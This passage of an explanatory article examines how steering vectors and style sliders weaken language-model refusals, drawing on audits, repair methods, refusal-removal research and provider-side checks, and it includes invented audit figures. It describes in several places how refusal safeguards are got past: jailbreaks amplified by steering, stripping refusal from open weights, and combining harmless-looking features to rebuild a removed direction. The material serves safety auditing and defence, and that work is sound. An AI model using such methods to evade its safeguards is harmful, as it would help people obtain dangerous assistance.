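| How do I make a bomb? | 4 | 3.2 | Refused, as before |
| The same request, disguised | 3.5 | 2.7 | Answered |
| How do volcanoes erupt? | 0 | −0.8 | Answered, as before |

A builder who tried only the first and last requests would conclude that the slider was safe.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues looked for this overlap in a larger audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026). They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness, and applied each at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave the models harmful requests, both in plain form and with two simple jailbreaks.

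On plain requests, steering usually changed the harmful-compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the jailbreaks, some traits raised it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Sycophancy generally made the models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect, but so did openness, and a vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer. A vector's overlap with refusal predicted its effect much better. In the five models above 3 billion parameters, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits on one of the jailbreaks. Each of these figures is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern was similar on plain requests and on the other jailbreak.

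The audit also shows how the effect changes with scale. Its regression slopes give the rise in harmful compliance, in percentage points per unit of strength, for every 0.1 by which a vector's cosine similarity points further away from refusal:

| Model | Plain requests | One jailbreak | Another jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 18.1 | 15.4 |
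| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.9 | 19.3 | 24.2 |

Model size makes little difference on plain requests. With the jailbreaks, the larger models are far more sensitive to the same overlap, although they answered fewer harmful requests before steering. This trend comes from a single model family, and size isn't the only influence. On the first of these jailbreaks, the figure for Llama 2 7B is 3.7, less than a third of that for the Qwen model of the same size. Still, a company can't assume that a larger model will be safer to steer.

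Overlap can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. The vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector pointed away from refusal and reduced them. A model with a formality slider might therefore answer more harmful requests at the casual end and refuse more harmless ones at the formal end.

Overlap with the refusal direction probably isn't the whole explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even steering in a random direction can make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A post about that work, *Rogue Scalpel*, adds that correlation with the refusal direction doesn't simply explain the effect, and that it is hard to predict which vector will fail on which request. A builder can use overlap to discard the worst vectors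 early, but vectors with low overlap still need testing.

### Why plain requests aren't enough

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) show that testing with plain requests can be misleading. They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to reduce false refusals, using five methods set up to preserve refusal of harmful requests. On plain harmful requests, most of the steered models were about as safe as before, and their general abilities were mostly preserved.

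They then combined 100 harmful requests with 25 existing jailbreaks. Steering reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe replies from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method. The other three models also became less safe with every method, though by smaller amounts.

Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations to find out why. Jailbroken requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects jailbroken ones.

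### Repairing the vector

If a vector points partly away from refusal, a builder can subtract that part, just as they could subtract reply length from a formality vector. Li and colleagues tried this on all nine traits, and it reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. On Qwen2.5 32B with one of the jailbreaks, the average change fell from 17.9 points to 14.5.

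The overlap predicts well which vectors will weaken safeguards, but removing it leaves most of the weakening in place. Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and they removed only one. Later layers may also rebuild the part they subtracted. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the first reason, finding that even five directions together didn't fully capture refusal in two small models.

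Two of the same researchers had better results when they let an optimizer find the part to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a single direction and subtract it from the steering vector. The training rewards refusing harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered model does. It also penalizes any loss of the intended trait and any increase in false refusals. (They call the method CAST, but it has nothing to do with conditional activation steering.)

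They tested it with vectors for three traits: willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate, averaged over the traits and over seven versions of the requests, one plain and six with jailbreaks.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
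| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction subtracted | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned repair brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama to within a point of its own. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% of the original effect on the trait in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On harmless requests with alarming words, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. That result depends on the penalty for false refusals. When Li and Kasneci left it out in one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points.

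They also tested a vector that only makes replies shorter, which is closer to what a product would offer. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised average harmful compliance from 24.5% to 32.5%. After the repair, the rate was 12.2%, and the replies were just as short. The effect varied widely between jailbreaks. The original vector made one succeed 26 percentage points more often and another 21 points less often, so someone who tested only the second would have concluded that shortening replies makes the model safer.

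A repaired vector still needs to be audited. With the repaired vector for willingness to accept correction at the highest strength on Llama, harmful compliance with one jailbreak was still 12.5 points above the unsteered rate, compared with 47.2 points before the repair. Li and Kasneci did not test models above 14 billion parameters, although the March audit found the largest effects at 32 billion. Repairing each vector takes 90 minutes to two hours on one GPU, which is practical for a shared slider but not for a million personal vectors.

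Xiong and colleagues tried a less demanding repair that changes the examples instead of the finished vector. They rebuilt the helpfulness vector from 50 harmless requests paired with compliance and 50 harmful ones paired with refusal. On Llama 3 8B, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 36% to 5%, close to the 4% without steering. With a jailbreak, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model refused 1% of harmless requests, compared with 0% with the original helpfulness vector and 2% without steering.

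A builder could adapt this repair to formality by adding contrast pairs in which both replies refuse a harmful request, one formally and one casually, so that only the tone differs. This needs testing, because Xiong and colleagues tried their repair on only one vector and one model.

### Auditing the formality slider

An audit should test the same model version, system prompt, vector and strengths that the company will ship. It needs three sets of requests, for example 400 that are openly harmful, 400 that are harmful but disguised, and 400 that are harmless. Half of the harmless ones should be ordinary and half should contain alarming words. Existing safety benchmarks and specialist evaluators can supply the harmful requests, so the company doesn't have to invent jailbreaks. If the slider will be available in German, some of the requests should be in German.

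The company sends every request at every slider position, including zero. With five positions, that makes 6,000 replies. Here are invented results:

| Slider position | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (casual) | 24 of 400 | 76 of 400 | 6 of 400 |
| −50 | 13 of 400 | 51 of 400 | 8 of 400 |
| 0 | 8 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 10 of 400 |
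| 50 | 7 of 400 | 37 of 400 | 14 of 400 |
| 100 (formal) | 7 of 400 | 35 of 400 | 27 of 400 |

The casual end weakens refusal, and the formal end nearly triples false refusals, so testing a single position would have missed one of these problems. The company also can't test one end and assume that the other has the opposite effect. In the March audit, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, but Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama 3.1 8B in either direction could weaken refusal. The middle positions matter too, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for refusal separated harmful from harmless requests best at intermediate strengths, and that the separation shrank at higher strengths.

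At position −100, the number of plain harmful requests answered rises from 8 to 24, or from 2% to 6%. The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.02 · 0.98 / 400 + 0.06 · 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.0138

or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be chance, though the true figure could be much smaller or larger than 4.

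This calculation treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but both respond to the same 400 requests. Suppose the model answered 6 of the requests at both positions, 2 only at zero and 18 only at −100. Pairing the replies by request narrows the interval to about 1.8 to 6.2 points. It also identifies the 18 new answers, which reviewers can read to see whether they share a subject or how much harm each could do.

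At position −50, the rise from 8 to 13 answered requests is 1.25 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.0 to 3.5, so the company can't conclude that −50 is safe. Even if the model had answered exactly 8 requests at both positions, the interval would reach almost 2 points in either direction. With 4,000 requests per position and the same 2% rate, the interval would reach about 0.6 points. A company that wants to rule out a rise of more than one point therefore needs thousands of harmful requests.

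### Sliders in combination

Two sliders can each pass alone and still fail together. Suppose casual tone and warmth each lower the refusal score by 0.4. A disguised request that starts at 3.5 drops to 3.1 with either slider alone, which is still above the threshold of 3, but to 2.7 with both. For five sliders, the audit should therefore cover the same 32 extreme combinations as the accuracy tests. At 1,200 requests per combination, that means 38,400 replies. One of the 32 will probably look bad by chance, so the company should retest the worst few on new requests.

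These tests should also include other parts of the product. A developer's system prompt may already tell the model to be agreeable, and a safety filter that steers towards refusal may partly cancel the tone control or add to the false refusals the control causes. If developers can write their own system prompts, the provider can test a few typical ones and give developers the harmless half of the audit to run themselves.

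### Judging the replies

The result also depends on who or what decides that a reply is a refusal. Xiong and colleagues used two automatic judges on harmful requests from the same benchmark. One recognizes the wording of a rejection, and the other judges whether the reply complies with the request. For Llama 3 8B, they gave these refusal rates:

| Judge | Unsteered | Helpfulness control | JSON control |
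|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes rejections | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Judges compliance | 86% | 30% | 83% |

The helpfulness control weakened refusal according to both judges, but the drop was 14 points by one and 56 by the other. The company should use one judge for all positions of the control and check it against human labels. Li and Kasneci's judge of false refusals matched human labels on 248 of 250 replies. The people checking should read more of the harmful answers than of the clear refusals, because mistakes on harmful answers matter most.

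Incoherent replies need a separate count. Li and colleagues excluded them from the harmful-compliance rate, which works when there are few of them. If a strong position made a third of the replies incoherent, the rate would describe only the other two-thirds, and the position would already have failed the coherence test.

A control can also change safeguards other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three small models towards one goal at a time and measured the effects in nine areas, including bias, honesty and social behavior. Steering meant to reduce made-up facts shifted the models' political answers by anywhere from 28% left to 25% right. For a formality slider, the company might check whether formal replies flatter the user more or state uncertain facts with more confidence.

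### When a position fails

The simplest response to the invented results is to shorten the slider. The company could move the casual limit to −50 if a larger test finds no problems at that position, and lower the formal limit until false refusals return to normal. Users would lose some range, but they may need the most extreme positions least.

If people want the full range, the company can repair the vector and repeat the audit, or replace the vector with written instructions. Before switching to instructions, it should test them on the same requests, because telling a model to be casual could also affect what it refuses. For JSON, the company can avoid the vector by using a written instruction and a program that checks the output.

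The company could also set the steering strength to zero whenever a classifier flags a request, so that the model refuses as it normally would. The reply would lose its casual tone, but few people mind whether a refusal is casual. However, this works only for requests that the classifier flags, and disguised requests are both the hardest to detect and the ones that steering affects most.

Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the place where it acts changes. A new model version also needs another audit, even if the old vector still produces the right tone, because the new version may represent refusal differently.

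## Limiting deliberate misuse

An ordinary user might accidentally weaken a model's refusals by moving a slider to "casual", but someone who wants the refusals gone will try every setting of every control. How much the controls help that person depends on what they could already do without them, which differs greatly between open and hosted models.

### Open models

People can suppress refusal in an open model by changing its activations. The provider can't prevent this, because whoever downloads the weights also chooses the software that runs them. Users can also remove any cap on steering strength from the code.

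Many people don't need to steer a model themselves, because they can download one that someone else has already stripped of refusal. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate this, some of them downloaded millions of times. The count was about 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). These counts miss models that people modify and keep on their own computers, and they may count a model several times if it is uploaded in several formats. The total also depends on what one counts, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which studied open models with altered safeguards, drew on 8,608 repositories.

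The people who download these models are themselves at risk of getting a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues point out that individuals upload most of the models, and that users can't easily tell whether the uploader also added one.

A hosted slider on an open model gives a determined person little they couldn't get elsewhere. It could still help someone who lacks the skill or patience to run a model, so the company should test it for misuse.

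Evidence of harm from models stripped of their refusals is mostly anecdotal, because developers can't see what people do on their own machines. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. The developer of one tool for removing refusals argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. This argument supports letting people modify open models, but it has less force against limits on one company's hosted service.

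### Refusal training that resists removal

The developer of an open model can make refusal harder to remove, but only before releasing the weights. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied whether it helps to vary how refusals begin.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 80 harmful requests, and every refusal starts with "I'm sorry". To make that opening more probable, training pushes the activations for all 80 requests in much the same direction. Refusal then depends heavily on one direction, which makes it easier to disable. If the refusals start in different ways, the pushes spread out. Labunets measures the spread by stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the signal. For the opening tokens alone, it is

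stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that have the most common opening)

| Openings of the 80 refusals | Share of the most common | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| Half the same, half varied | 50% | 2 |
| 16 openings, used five times each | 6.25% | 16 |

The spread inside a model is much smaller, because its activations also depend on its existing predictions and on every layer in between. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the stable rank of the refusal activations was only about 1 to 3.

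To test whether variety helps, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Each copy trained until it refused about 60% of the questions, so that all started from a similar level. When Labunets then disabled one refusal direction in each copy, those trained on more varied openings kept more of their refusals.

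The method is attractive because a developer only has to reword the training examples. But the evidence comes from one small model, English text and one kind of attack, which removes a single direction. Labunets did not test attacks on several directions and calls varied refusals "unlikely a complete defense". Later training might also undo the benefit. Refusal was harder to remove from the version of OLMo 2 1B published after the first stage of instruction training than from the three published after it, although the refusal direction had hardly changed. A developer therefore has to test the finished model.

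Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, build in redundancy more directly. They find a direction that the model relies on to refuse, block it during training, and teach the model to refuse without it. They repeat this for ten rounds, keeping all the earlier directions blocked. After training, blocking all ten directions at once in Llama 3 8B raised the harmful-compliance rate from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model trained with only the latest direction blocked in each round, the rate rose to 97%.

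Across five models and six jailbreaks, the training also reduced the average harmful-compliance rate from 28% to 1.6%, though one jailbreak still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. The models refused ordinary requests about as rarely as before, but false refusals of harmless requests with alarming words rose from an average of 8% to 20%, measured on 50 such requests per model.

Attackers can adapt to a defense, and few tests allow for this. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) edits a finished model so that an attacker looking for its refusal direction finds a decoy instead. The edit takes about two minutes on one GPU. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%, but the rate rose to 65% against an attacker who kept adapting. Three other defenses, which require much more training, ended up with rates between 58% and 75%.

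These tests assume that the attacker has no copy of the unprotected model and doesn't fine-tune the protected one. The defense can't prevent misuse of a model whose original weights are already public, since anyone can use those instead.

Refusal training also doesn't remove what the model knows. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current safeguards for open models don't eliminate harmful knowledge learned in initial training, though it proposes a tuning method to make safeguards harder to remove. Developers can also leave some of that material out of the training data. WYSU mentions early research in which filtering out content about making biological weapons reduced how often models gave harmful information. A model can't reveal what it never learned, even when its refusals are gone, but filtering may also remove material that doctors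 and researchers need.

### Presets and sliders on a hosted model

The provider of a hosted closed model applies every steering vector itself, so it can refuse any setting. But attackers can already misuse models through prompts. WYSU reports that people have got past chatbots' refusals by phrasing requests as poems, and have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. A steering control should be judged by how much it adds to the misuse that prompting already allows.

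Fixed presets limit an attacker to settings the provider has tested, but the attacker will choose the least safe one. A preset that few ordinary users pick therefore matters as much for safety as a popular one. An attacker can also try the same request at several settings. In the invented audit of the formality slider, the model answered 8 of 400 plain harmful requests with the slider at zero, but someone who also tried the casual end would get answers to 26.

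Some of that increase comes from having two attempts, since a model's replies vary even without steering. The fair comparison is with two attempts with steering set to zero. If the presets together yield no more harmful answers than the same number of unsteered attempts, they add almost nothing to what a prompt can do.

A bounded slider gives users more settings to try, but the provider can limit the number by rounding each request to the nearest tested position. The server has to enforce the limits, because a user can alter what the app sends, for example by requesting 500 when the slider on the screen stops at 100.

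The number of settings grows quickly as the provider gives users more choice:

| What the user can choose | Settings to test |
|---|---|
| One of five presets | 5 |
| Positions on five sliders, five positions each | 3,125 |
| Any two of 65,000 features, at one fixed strength | About 2.1 billion |
| A vector of 4,096 numbers | No practical limit |

### What removing features can miss

A searchable list of features lets an attacker choose which direction to steer the model in, as well as how strongly. Before launching Ember, a steering service it ended in February 2026, Goodfire removed features for dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It also added filters for user inputs and model outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features.

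*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include features that were never active, so they don't show that the smaller model had more harmful ones. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the chat data used to train the SAEs. McGrath and colleagues judged that publishing SAEs for these models would not meaningfully raise the risk from biological weapons or persuasion because the models weren't capable enough, an argument that a provider of a much stronger model couldn't rely on.

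Removing a feature takes its name off the list, but the model can still move in that direction. Suppose activations have two numbers and the provider removes the feature (1, 0). Two harmless-looking features remain, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Either one at strength 2 moves the activation 1.2 units along the removed direction. With both at strength 2, the total is

2 · (0.6, 0.8) + 2 · (0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, 0)

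which is the removed feature at strength 2.4. A provider that checked only the labels, or tested only one feature at a time, would miss this.

Labels also don't fully describe what features do. McGrath and colleagues found clusters of features for finely distinguished behaviors, but had not verified that the features in a cluster had different effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along geometrically different refusal directions had broadly similar effects, and mostly changed how the model worded its refusals. Removing one feature labeled "refusal" could therefore leave others with nearly the same effect. A harmless label also doesn't guarantee a harmless effect, as Li and colleagues found with their vector for openness.

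Publishing a short list of tested features is safer than deleting suspicious ones from a long list. Two hundred approved features form 19,900 possible pairs, and screening each pair with 100 harmful requests takes about two million replies. That is expensive but possible, and a provider that allows only one feature at a time can skip the pair screening. Researchers who need the full catalog can apply for it, as they could at Goodfire.

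### Vectors from users and fine-tuning services

Letting users supply their own steering vectors carries the most risk, but several providers already offer something comparable. They let customers fine-tune closed models, which can make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, in which the provider runs classifiers on the training examples and rejects a data set if they flag too much of it.

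OpenAI has also checked fine-tuned models before enabling them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reproduces a log in which OpenAI's service evaluates a newly tuned model against its usage policies. In that study, versions of GPT-4o-mini tuned on two general instruction data sets were on average safer than the original, though the estimates varied widely. This is reassuring about ordinary customers, but it doesn't show how well the checks stop someone trying to evade them.

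A steering vector is harder to inspect than a training set. A text classifier can flag a training example that teaches a model to help with a crime, but a steering vector may be a list of 4,096 numbers, with no text to classify. Comparing the vector with known refusal directions catches only the clearest cases, so the provider also has to test the steered model's replies.

A fine-tuned model stays the same after it is checked, but a service that accepts a new vector with every request has no time to test any of them. The provider can solve this by making customers register each vector in advance. It tests the vector at the strengths the customer wants and stores it, and the customer can then request it only by name and at an approved strength. At 6,000 replies per audit, testing ten vectors for each of 1,000 customers would require 60 million replies, so this option suits a small number of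 vetted developers.

Someone without access to a closed model's activations can't compute a steering vector in the usual way and would have to search for one by trial and error, which is slow and leaves a record. A provider that returns activations and also accepts arbitrary vectors removes this obstacle, so it should consider carefully whether to offer both to the same customer.

Without these restrictions, a user-supplied vector probably poses more risk than a fine-tuning job, because the customer can change the vector at any moment and nobody can read it. The restrictions might bring the risk down to that of a fine-tuning job. Even without them, the provider of a hosted model can filter replies and close accounts, which it can't do once it has released the weights.

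### Checks around the model

The server should check the sum of all requested changes, since the two features in the earlier example look harmless only when considered separately. It can limit the sum's length and its component along directions known to affect refusal. If a combination exceeds a limit, rejecting it with an explanation is better than silently weakening it. The same limits should apply to developers and their end users, or an attacker could get around them by opening a developer account.

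Providers can use logs to detect attacks that are not apparent from any single request. For example, one account might send the same blocked request at 40 different settings. To detect this, the provider needs to record the account, the model version, the vector, the strength and whether a filter intervened. The settings take only a few bytes per request, but the conversations are private, so the provider should restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed time. A novelist adjusting the tone of a violent scene could produce a similar pattern, so a person should review the case before the provider closes an account.

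The last check is a separate classifier that reads the request and the finished reply. It doesn't receive the steering vector, so the vector can't change its score directly. The vector can change the score of a detector inside the steered model if that detector reads activations after the layer where the vector is applied. The provider should place such a detector before that layer and test it with steering on.

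An outside filter also covers attacks that don't involve steering. Muhamed and colleagues found that one jailbreak, which works through the meaning of a request, still succeeded 36% of the time on their protected version of Llama 3 8B. They recommend adding input classifiers for such attacks.

The provider still has to audit the control itself. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers in the invented audit. With the control at zero, the share of harmful requests that get an answer falls from 2% to 0.2%, and at the casual end it falls from 6% to 0.6%. An attacker who sends the same requests at both settings still gets three times as many answers at the casual end, and the ratio will be higher if the filter has more trouble recognizing harmful answers in a casual style.
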